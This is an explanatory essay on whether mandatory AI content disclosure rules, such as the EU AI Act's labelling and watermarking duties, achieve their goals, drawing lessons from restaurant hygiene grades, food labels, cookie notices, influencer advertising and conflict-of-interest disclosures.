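# Do mandatory AI content disclosure rules achieve their goals?

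## What AI disclosure rules require and what they are meant to achieve

AI disclosure rules are laws that require companies, and sometimes other organisations and individuals, to reveal that a text, image, recording or conversation comes from artificial intelligence. They are a recent form of mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give people information in the hope that they, or whoever must provide it, will act differently. Older forms include food labels, loan terms and the "ad" tag on sponsored posts. The European Union's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. China, South Korea, India and some US states have their own mandates. In *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), published the day the EU rules took effect, the European Commission explained that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI output from human work, and that those who can recognise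 AI output can better protect themselves from deception.

### Four kinds of disclosure

An AI disclosure rule can require one or more of four things. One is a notice that a person is talking to a machine. For example, a bank might state above the first reply in its help window that an automated assistant will answer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the official but non-binding reading of Article 50, AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts must also disclose whom they are acting for.

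A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, telling them that AI made or altered a piece of content. For example, a watch advertisement that uses AI to show a film star praising the product might carry a small "AI-generated" caption or icon in the corner. The EU requires visible labels on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

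A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to content that software can read and a person usually cannot. For example, a student who pastes a paragraph from Anthropic's chatbot Claude into an essay sees ordinary prose. Kovalchuk (2026) reports in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 place an invisible watermark in their text. A detector, which is software that looks for such a mark, may find it.

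A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about how the file was made. A picture editor at a newspaper might open a photograph and read which camera took it, when, and which program cropped it afterwards. The cryptographic signature makes later tampering detectable. The usual format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record can be used to confirm that a photograph is authentic as well as to identify a synthetic one.

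These kinds of disclosure overlap in practice. Software reads provenance records, so a lawmaker can treat them as a type of machine-readable mark. Recital 133 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists cryptographic proof of provenance alongside watermarks, metadata and fingerprints as possible techniques. A platform can also read a hidden mark and then display a visible label.

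### Five goals

Lawmakers seldom give a single reason for these duties. In one paragraph of its guidelines the European Commission names fraud, democracy, personal autonomy, human dignity, intellectual property and the credibility of the media. Most of what lawmakers state or imply comes down to five goals:

- Preventing deception, so that nobody takes a fabricated video for a real one or a program for a person.
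- Letting people choose. For chatbots, the Commission wants users to avoid relying on the system too heavily and to adjust their trust to what they are dealing with. A user who reads the notice and happily carries on has still made an informed choice.
- Protecting trust in genuine material. If any footage might be synthetic, people may stop believing true footage as well.
- Making content traceable. The reader of the mark may be a platform's software or an investigator, and no member of the public need ever see it. A further recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 120*, ties AI marks to the separate duty of the largest platforms to find and reduce risks to democratic processes.
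- Deterring harmful use. Lawmakers imply this goal more than they state it. A forger who expects a mark to expose the forgery has less reason to make it.

A rule can meet one of these goals and miss another, mainly because "made with AI" and "misleading" are different properties. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) separates a process goal, telling viewers how content was made, from an impact goal, making content less likely to mislead them. A law that correctly labeled every AI-made item would flag a digital painting that was generated from a text prompt and deceives nobody, but it would miss a real video clip with a false caption that does deceive people. News reports often confuse the two properties. For example, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) described the aim of the European rules as letting people know at once whether online content is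 "real or fake", which a label about the use of AI cannot tell them.

A rule requiring AI labels may make it clearer how content was made but also reduce trust in accurate material made with AI, and changing the label's wording does not solve this problem. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine labelling terms fitted twenty types of content. Respondents linked "AI-generated" most consistently with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and linked "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, however it was made. This favours "AI-generated" for rules meant only to disclose how content was made. But respondents also said that either kind of term would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. Although these answers were self-reported, experiments with news headlines also found that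 an AI label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, doubt that the usual label achieves even openness, because readers who see "AI-generated" tend to assume that AI produced the whole item, when a journalist may have written the text and used a tool to tidy it. They also argue that a label alone does not give people real power over what they see, which requires controls such as a filter for AI content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that a message can be just as persuasive when it is honestly labeled as AI-generated. Such a label meets the goal of informing readers, but not the goal of blunting mass-produced propaganda.

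### The chain from mark to behaviour

For a label to alter what somebody believes or does, six things have to happen in order:

1. Someone marks the content.
2. The mark survives copying, editing and posting.
3. The platform shows it.
4. The viewer notices it.
5. The viewer understands it.
6. The viewer changes a belief or an action.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar chain for older disclosure laws in the United States, but as a cycle in which the public reacts to the information, and the firms that disclosed it notice the reaction and change their conduct. Changing firms' conduct was the real purpose of many of those laws, and it also matters for AI rules whose goal is deterrence.

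Disclosure can fail at every step between the AI tool and the viewer, and EU law permits some of these failures. The European Commission treats people who make deepfakes and post them on social media in a personal capacity as exempt from the duty to label them, although the company behind the tool must still embed a machine-readable mark. Taking a screenshot of a file, changing its format or simply re-saving it is enough to separate it from its provenance record, Kovalchuk notes. Platforms that merely host other people's content have no duty under the AI Act to keep or display marks, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to do so. Even when a label is displayed, viewers may not notice it. Wittenberg and colleagues expect people to notice new labels at first and then start to overlook them, as they did with web banners. Understanding of labels also varies with language, and their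 Chinese respondents interpreted the word "artificial" quite differently from the other respondents.

Losses at each link multiply. Suppose that makers mark 80% of AI content, that 50% of those marks survive, that platforms show 60% of the surviving marks, and that viewers notice 40% of the labels on show. These figures are invented for illustration. The share of AI content with a label that somebody notices is then

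0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.096,

or fewer than one item in ten. Out of 1,000 items, 800 start with a mark, 400 keep it, 240 display a label and 96 have a label that a viewer notices. Some of those viewers will misread it, and others will shrug.

The arithmetic also affects where enforcement would help most. If a regulator raised marking from 80% to 100%, the final count would rise from 96 to 120. If instead every mark survived posting, it would rise to 192. A regulator who polices only the makers of AI tools is working on the step that, in this example, has the least room for improvement.

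Some goals need only part of the chain. An investigator tracing a fake, for example, needs a mark that exists and survives, plus a working detector, but does not need viewers to notice anything. The multiplication also treats all content as alike, but the 200 items that never received a mark are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Overload, evasion and box-ticking

Overload means that people face too many notices to heed. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of his book with Carl Schneider, the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar distinguishes two ways it arises. A single disclosure can be too dense to absorb, or many short, clear disclosures can pile up until nobody reads any. His example of the second is the American mortgage. A federal agency redesigned one disclosure form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests, but borrowers receive at least 50 forms at the actual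 signing. Ben-Shahar compares attention to common land on which every lawmaker grazes another animal without counting those already there. AI labels are short, so density is a minor worry, but accumulation is a serious one because more items will qualify for a label as more ordinary work involves AI.

Wittenberg and colleagues point out that when platforms ask users to declare their own use of AI, the people whose use does the most harm are the least likely to comply. Technical marks reduce this evasion but don't eliminate it. Kovalchuk describes someone who runs a modified open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and alter) on private machines, where no company oversees the output. The law also can't directly reach state-backed propagandists outside the EU. Labels on other people's content may even make evaders' unlabelled content more convincing. Warnings from fact-checkers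 have made posts without warnings look more credible, including false ones, and Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that AI labels could produce a similar "implied authenticity effect", in which people become more likely to believe unlabelled content is real once other content carries labels.

Box-ticking is compliance in form without effect, with or without bad faith. *Disclosure* (2019), by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators ASIC and AFM, describes firms that make mandatory information hard to find or follow, or provide it too late to influence a decision. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Disclosure as being necessary but not sufficient* records the regulators' warning that industry must not "hide behind technical compliance". The AI equivalent might be a company that embeds metadata in every image, tests it and files the results, while knowing that most copies will lose the metadata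 before reaching an audience.

### Compliance and outcome

Compliance means doing what a rule requires. An outcome is a change in what the rule is meant to affect, such as the number of people deepfakes deceive. Compliance and outcomes require different evidence, and evidence of compliance is much easier to collect. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code commit to documenting their compliance process, testing their marks before release and training staff. An inspector can check all of this without learning whether viewers were better informed.

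Fung and colleagues distinguish a disclosure law that changes behaviour from one that achieves its purpose. In their example, Congress required nutrition labels because it wanted less heart disease. The law has no effect if shoppers ignore the labels, but it also fails if they use them to pick biscuits that are low in calories and high in saturated fat. An AI label that led readers to dismiss accurate reports would fail in the same way. Because disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, proposed holding financial firms to account for whether customers end up with the right product as well as for the information supplied.

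Ben-Shahar thinks mandated disclosure has such a poor record that it should be abandoned altogether. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, the law professor Ryan Bubb replied that a blanket presumption against disclosure is as careless as blanket faith in it, and that researchers should test which disclosures work. Bubb's argument is more convincing, but the testing is hard because it requires comparing what happened under a rule with what would have happened without it. Economists call the latter the counterfactual, and *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* ranks constructing a credible one as the most demanding part of reviewing a rule after the fact.

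Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of adults in a country who believe a typical deepfake falls from 30% in the year before a labelling law to 24% in the year after. Over the same period, the share falls from 30% to 25% in a similar country with no such law, because people there have grown used to AI video. The law then accounts for only about one of the six percentage points.

It is hard to find a similar country that the European rule hasn't affected. Kovalchuk reports that Anthropic introduced its text watermark worldwide, so Claude's users outside Europe are no longer an unaffected comparison group. The law's phased start offers another comparison. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, while newer systems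 needed them from the first day. For four months, marked and unmarked output could both lawfully circulate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the newer systems probably made more convincing fakes.

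## Restaurant grades and food labels: when disclosure changes behaviour

Advocates of disclosure have long cited Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades as proof that disclosure can work. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

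County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but owners did not have to show customers the result. Each inspection starts at 100 points, and the inspector deducts a fixed number for each fault: five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches, two for a toilet that works but is dirty. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its numerical score instead of a letter.

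### What Jin and Leslie found

The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), treated the new rule as a natural experiment. The rule was introduced suddenly, and inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so some restaurants received a card months before others. The county's 88 incorporated cities also adopted the rule on different dates. Until a city did, its restaurants received the same card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare each restaurant with itself over time, and compulsory posting with voluntary posting.

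Average scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but the grade cards account for less than a third of the rise. Jin and Leslie attributed about 8.1 points to a change in July 1997, when the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, and 2.3 points to a smaller change in March 1998. Compulsory posting of the cards added 4.4 points, or 5.3%, while voluntary posting added 3.25 points.

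Inspection results matched to sales tax records show how customers responded. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Under compulsory posting, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Restaurants with a B gained about 0.7%, and those with a C lost about 1%.

Where posting was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3%, and B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse than A restaurants. Jin and Leslie suspect that customers had heard that posting was compulsory and took an empty window to mean that the inspector had not visited yet. An owner with a B could then hide the card without customers assuming a bad grade. AI labels could mislead in the same way through the implied authenticity effect, in which people take unlabelled content to be authentic.

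The study became famous for its findings on illness. Hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Los Angeles admissions for other digestive disorders, which clean kitchens should not affect, rose by 2.9%. Using a fuller statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

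### The dispute over illness

Nobody examined that estimate for nearly 15 years. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it from the same hospital records and showed that it does not hold up. They had planned to use food-related admissions as the main outcome in a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, but the numbers were too erratic to reveal even a 20% effect, so they wondered how the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

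Jin and Leslie's records ran from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to 1983–2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer series includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit Southern California, peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which has no restaurant grades.

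The outbreak had not reached Northern California, so the state as a whole was a poor comparison. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test by applying the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, yet the model produced an "effect" as large as the one for Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the model itself. The aim was to measure how far food-related admissions in Los Angeles had moved relative to other places, and then to subtract the same comparison for other digestive disorders, in case something had changed in hospitals generally. Economists call this a triple difference. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the changes after 1998, in logarithms of admissions, were:

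| Type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect of grading is 0.00 − (−0.01) = 0.01, which is practically zero. (The paper gives 0.02, from unrounded figures.) The original model, however, used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area. Food-related admissions there were falling and other digestive admissions were rising, so the model averaged them into a change of −0.05 that fitted neither. Compared with that average, Los Angeles appeared to have an unusual fall in food-related admissions and an unusual rise in other digestive admissions. Together, these two errors produced an estimated effect of −0.28, equivalent to a fall of about 24%.

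Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote Jin and Leslie as agreeing that estimates from the corrected model are "more trustworthy".

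The spillover explanation is weak. Handan-Nader and Ho point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the decline began in 1994, well before any restaurant had posted a grade card. A spillover should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, the drop appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998.

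The cards may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year in the original data, so one outbreak can hide any effect of cleaner kitchens. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

### Grade inflation and what survives

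The higher inspection scores have a different weakness, which Jin and Leslie noticed. Scores were spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards they spiked sharply at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. The most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short.

Some of the improvement was nevertheless real. Jin and Leslie looked separately at building faults, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, which an inspector can't easily ignore because the next inspector will see them too. Points lost for these faults fell by about 19%.

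Elsewhere, grades became less informative. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades no longer helped diners choose. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and grading diverted inspectors from serious hazards to grade disputes. In Los Angeles, according to the website Transparency Policy, the share of restaurants with an A rose from an initial 58% to 83% by 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

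The finding on revenue is the most secure of the three. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it or offer evidence against it, and it comes from tax records, which lenient inspectors cannot inflate. So there is good evidence that customers responded to the grades, reasonable evidence that restaurants cleaned up somewhat, and no credible evidence that fewer people fell ill. Lawmakers relied most on the illness finding, the weakest of the three. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they identified.

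### Calorie counts on menus

Calorie labels have a small effect, supported by better evidence. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools health research. Eighteen were randomised trials, and 16 of the 25 took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets.

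The main result comes from 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Calorie labels reduced the energy in the food people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. One standard deviation for an average meal is 185 kilocalories, so the reduction is about 11 kilocalories (plausible range 6 to 15), or 1.8% of a 600-kilocalorie meal. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* compares this to roughly two almonds.

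Clarke and colleagues rate this finding as high certainty, which means further research is unlikely to change it much. They are less confident in a larger estimate, that people actually ate 35 kilocalories less, because it comes from only eight studies, mostly short laboratory ones.

Eleven kilocalories might still matter across a whole population, as Clarke and colleagues argue, because people choose meals every day. But it is a small effect for a label that is accurate, easy to read and printed beside the item when people choose. The review did not assess another possible benefit, which is that restaurants and manufacturers might change their food when they have to publish the calories.

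### Trans fat and the makers' response

Most of the effect of trans fat labelling came from how food makers responded. Trans fat is an industrially hardened fat that raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration required food labels to state the amount in each serving if it exceeded half a gram.

*Friend or PHO?* recounts that the cracker brand Nabisco changed the recipes of some products before the deadline for adding a trans fat line to food labels, and labelled them free of trans fat. The regulator had expected recipe changes mainly in margarine, not large reductions in other foods.

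The best overall figures come from a pooled analysis of 60 studies in 11 countries, covering many kinds of food label. Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) reports that labelling was associated with 64% less trans fat and 9% less sodium in manufacturers' products. Few of the 60 studies measured manufacturers' recipes, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. According to World Obesity's *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, labels reduced consumers' energy and fat intake but did not significantly change their sodium intake.

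The fall in trans fat cannot be attributed to labels alone, because the press was warning people about it at the same time. But those warnings affected what shoppers bought only briefly. In a study of seven products containing trans fat, summarised by the website Disabled World, purchases of six dropped significantly for up to a week after news stories appeared. Three weeks later, purchases of half the products had gone back up. Recipe changes last longer and also affect shoppers who never read labels.

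One likely reason makers responded so strongly is that they could replace trans fat without making a cracker that customers liked less, whereas taking calories out of a burger usually means a smaller or different burger. The half-gram threshold also gave them a clear target, and "trans fat free" was a claim worth printing on the front of the box.

### The user route and the discloser route

Disclosure can therefore work in two ways. In the user route, people see the information and choose differently, as when a diner sees a C grade and eats next door instead. In the discloser route, those who must publish the information improve because they expect others to judge it. For example, a restaurant owner fixes the ventilation before an inspection, and diners benefit even if they never look at the grade.

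Disclosure can lead businesses to improve if enough customers pay attention, or if businesses fear that enough will, to make the improvement worth its cost. This helps explain how a label can change a market even though most shoppers ignore it. A trial in which volunteers order from a labelled menu can therefore miss most of a law's effect, because it doesn't measure how businesses respond.

Disclosers who expect to be judged can also respond in unhelpful ways. Some restaurant owners argued with inspectors instead of cleaning their kitchens, and some didn't display their grade cards where the law didn't require it. In both cases, customers got worse information than the rule was meant to provide.

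In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out two conditions for disclosure to succeed. People must receive the information when and where they already make decisions, in a form they can use. The discloser must then notice how people respond and have a reason to act on it. If either condition is not met, even accurate, public information may change nothing.

Ho reports that the three authors rated restaurant grading as one of only two "highly effective" systems they reviewed. They admired its simplicity and noted that the government and diners both want to avoid food poisoning. Ho and colleagues object that this verdict relied on the Los Angeles study alone. Losing the illness result undermines the verdict, but the conditions for disclosure to change behaviour remain plausible. Diners in Los Angeles saw the grade at the door as they decided whether to go in,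 and owners saw the difference in their takings.

### What to look for in a disclosure scheme

These cases suggest four features to look for in any disclosure scheme, including one for AI. One is a simple signal that ranks people's options. Everyone knows that an A is better than a B. The drawback of this simplicity is that a restaurant gains a great deal by raising its score from 89 to 90, but nothing by raising it from 90 to 100.

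Another is an inspector who is independent of the discloser, since few diners would trust a grade that the chef had awarded. The spike at 90 and San Diego's nearly universal As show that formal independence is not enough. Somebody also has to check the inspectors, and Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can do this.

The signal should also appear where people make their choice. Dai and Luca (2020) tested this in *Digitizing Disclosure* by putting San Francisco's existing hygiene scores on Yelp, where people look for restaurants. An earlier summary of the paper reports that intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. When the researchers added a prominent alert to the pages of the worst performers, intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to earn a second one, so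 the more visible display changed the restaurants' behaviour as well.

Finally, the discloser must be able to improve what it discloses. A restaurant can buy a better refrigerator, and a baker can use a different fat. If nobody can change the disclosed fact, publishing it may help people choose but can't make anything better.

A "made with AI" label identifies the origin of content but does not grade its quality or truth. A newspaper that checks every sentence of an AI-drafted article could carry the same label as one that checks none. A newspaper could not earn a better label by checking more carefully, and could avoid the label only by using less AI or concealing its use.

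This matters less when people want to know the origin itself. Someone who prefers hand-drawn illustrations can act on the label directly, and an illustrator who loses sales may go back to drawing by hand.

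## Privacy notices, adviser disclosures and influencer advertising: how disclosure fails

A diner can read a restaurant grade at a glance and act on it by eating elsewhere. Most mandated disclosures take more effort to use, and readers gain less from them. Software licences are an extreme case, and researchers have measured how many people look at them.

### Software licences and the informed minority

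A software licence is the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with a program and what the seller owes if it fails. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

In an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) describe the method in detail. Their data came from American households that had agreed to let a research company record every web page they visited. The researchers kept only companies that put the licence online without forcing buyers to click through it, so that opening it was a choice. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. They spent a median of 29 seconds on it, although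 an average licence of about 2,300 words takes eight to ten minutes to read. Many visitors were probably just browsing, but even among those who reached the checkout, only six of 3,534 opened the licence.

Some economists had argued that this need not matter. On their "informed minority" theory, a few careful readers protect everybody else, because a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone terms that the readers will accept. But this works only if there are enough readers. Suppose a program sells for $50 and decent technical support costs the seller $10 a copy. With 1,000 customers, a seller who includes support keeps 1,000 × $40 = $40,000. If only two customers read the terms, a seller who leaves support out loses those two but keeps the full $50 from everyone else, or 998 × $50 = $49,900. The seller recovers the cost of support only if at least 200 of the 1,000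 customers would refuse to buy without it.

The example uses invented prices, but the ratio is close to the real one. Bakos and colleagues estimated from the prices of support contracts that good terms cost a seller about 20% of the product's price, so about one buyer in five would have to read the terms for good ones to be worth offering. The actual share was about 200 times smaller. They also looked for shoppers who learned about licences elsewhere, such as on consumer review sites, and found three. Sellers may still behave well to protect their reputations, but the study did not test this.

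Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. The few who did read it were equally likely to buy whether the terms were balanced or one-sided.

### Cookie notices

An AI label is a few words long and appears on the content itself, so it is more like a cookie notice than a licence agreement. Cookie notices are also short, and they appear whether or not the visitor wants them. Visitors do respond to them, but how they respond depends heavily on how the website arranges the buttons.

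*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie consent notices on a German-language website with more than 80,000 visitors, varying where the notice appeared, what choices it offered and whether it nudged people towards agreeing. One version highlighted the "Accept" button, another gave both answers equal weight, and a third listed categories of cookie with the boxes already ticked. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and the nudges had a large effect on their answers.

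*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) reports two field experiments that compared eight kinds of consent pop-up, showing each participant several versions. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice blocked the page or appeared in a banner. These estimates are rough because there were only 40 participants, but the larger German experiment also found that design matters a great deal.

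Moving one button changed the answers of more than a fifth of visitors, which should not have happened if they were weighing up what the notice told them about tracking. The website profits from one of the two answers and can design the notice to encourage it. An AI labelling rule creates the same opportunity if it leaves the label's size, wording and position to a company that would rather nobody noticed it. The risk is smaller when the label asks for no decision, because there is no answer to steer, but the company can still make the label faint.

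### Influencers who do not declare their advertising

Licences and cookie notices at least appear on screen, but many influencers don't tell their followers when a post is advertising, even though EU consumer law requires it. The European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (2024) reports on a coordinated check of 576 influencers' social media posts by the Commission and the authorities of 22 member states, Norway and Iceland. Of these influencers, 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically said that it was advertising.

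Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain all of this. According to The Fashion Law, 82 of the influencers had more than a million followers and 301 had more than 100,000, and many were therefore running sizeable businesses. Eunews reports that 78% engaged in commercial activity but only 36% had registered as traders in their own country. National authorities were to contact 358 of the 576 influencers for further investigation.

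The 20% figure is the share of influencers who systematically disclose their advertising, not the share of adverts disclosed. An influencer who tagged nine adverts out of ten would fall into the other 80%. The sweep therefore shows that consistent compliance is rare, but not that four adverts in five are hidden.

A simple calculation explains why self-declaration breaks down. Let *c* be what an influencer loses by tagging a post, perhaps because followers scroll past it or the brand pays less. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch an untagged post and *F* the fine. An influencer who cares only about money will leave the tag off whenever

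*p* × *F* < *c*.

Suppose tagging an advert costs an influencer €200 and the fine for not tagging it is €5,000. The fine then deters the influencer only if the authorities catch more than 4% of untagged adverts. If they catch 1%, the expected fine is €50, and the actual fine would have to exceed €20,000 to make tagging worthwhile. Many influencers tag out of honesty or habit, but they bear a cost that competitors who don't tag avoid. If most rivals leave the tag off, those who tag also look unusually commercial.

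Followers could in theory correct for this by distrusting untagged recommendations. Standard economic theory similarly predicts that buyers will assume the worst when a seller keeps quiet about a product's quality. *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of research on disclosure laws, reports that people seldom reason this way. For example, film studios that expect bad reviews sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Audiences should infer that the film is bad, yet such films initially do better than films that critics have panned. Followers likewise fail to notice the missing tag on a paid post and take the post for a sincere recommendation.

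Undisclosed AI use is probably harder to police than undisclosed advertising. A sponsorship normally leaves a contract and a payment record that an investigator can ask to see, but an AI image generated on a home computer may leave no record outside that computer.

### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off than if the adviser had said nothing, even when the adviser follows the rules fully. A conflict of interest arises when an adviser gains from giving advice that is bad for the client, as when a doctor receives a fee for every patient who joins a drug trial. The usual remedy is to require the adviser to tell the client about the conflict.

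Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy with jars of coins. One volunteer, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators in the second group about their adviser's incentive.

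Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left the conflicted advisers better off and the estimators worse off.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. They may also feel that a client who has been warned is no longer owed the whole truth, an effect known as "moral licensing". A later survey, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), isolated moral licensing. In it, the researchers asked people to imagine advising someone on the number of jelly beans in a jar. In the scenario, the advisers knew that the jar held between 1,900 and 2,900, and would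 receive $50 if the other person guessed too high. Respondents thought it less unethical to suggest a number above 2,900 if the other person knew about the $50. The case was imaginary, but the researchers also reproduced the harmful effect in an experiment modelled on a homebuyer and an estate agent.

Disclosure can put pressure on the client too. In experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues, which Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman summarise, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Some did not want to deny the adviser a fee, and refusing the advice could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. In several of the experiments, disclosure made people more likely to follow the advice.

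These harms depend on the circumstances. Sah's group found that people were less likely to follow biased advice if someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict, if they could decide in private, or if they could change their minds later. All three make it less embarrassing to say no. Other experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms restrain advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that these results carry over to real life, because they think disclosure works best in laboratory tests that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A real doctor with a conflict may sincerely believe in the treatment. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be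 unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

The effect of disclosure also depends on whether the adviser can give up the conflict of interest. Some advisers can only disclose theirs, but a doctor can decline a drug company's money. After the 2009 industry payments to the eight highest-earning physician speakers were made public, their payments fell significantly the next year compared with those of the next eight, whose names stayed private. The evidence is thin, because only eight doctors were named and the top earners in one year tend to earn less the next anyway. But it fits the pattern of the restaurant owners, who were able to respond to disclosure by cleaning up their restaurants.

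These results do not transfer directly to AI labels, because disclosing the use of AI does not mean admitting to bad motives. Moral licensing could still occur. An editor who has labelled an article "AI-generated" may feel that readers have been warned, and so check the facts less carefully.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that failures like these are inherent in the method. Their argument follows a disclosure from the lawmaker through the company to the public.

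In their account, a lawmaker hears a "trouble story", such as a family losing its home, and has to be seen to respond. Disclosure is the easy response because it costs the treasury almost nothing, bans nothing, and hardly anyone opposes it. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act, the model for later laws on loan paperwork, by 92 votes to none. When the trouble continues, lawmakers blame the wording of the notice and add to it, and the notices accumulate.

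The company then has to work out what the law means, collect the facts and present them clearly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate the difficulty with the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish yearly crime figures. The counting rules are so confusing that one expert who audits colleges had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give total crimes rather than rates, so a large safe college can look worse than a small dangerous one. Encouraging students to report assaults also makes a college look more dangerous. When colleges had to hand out printed copies, one official found bins full of them.

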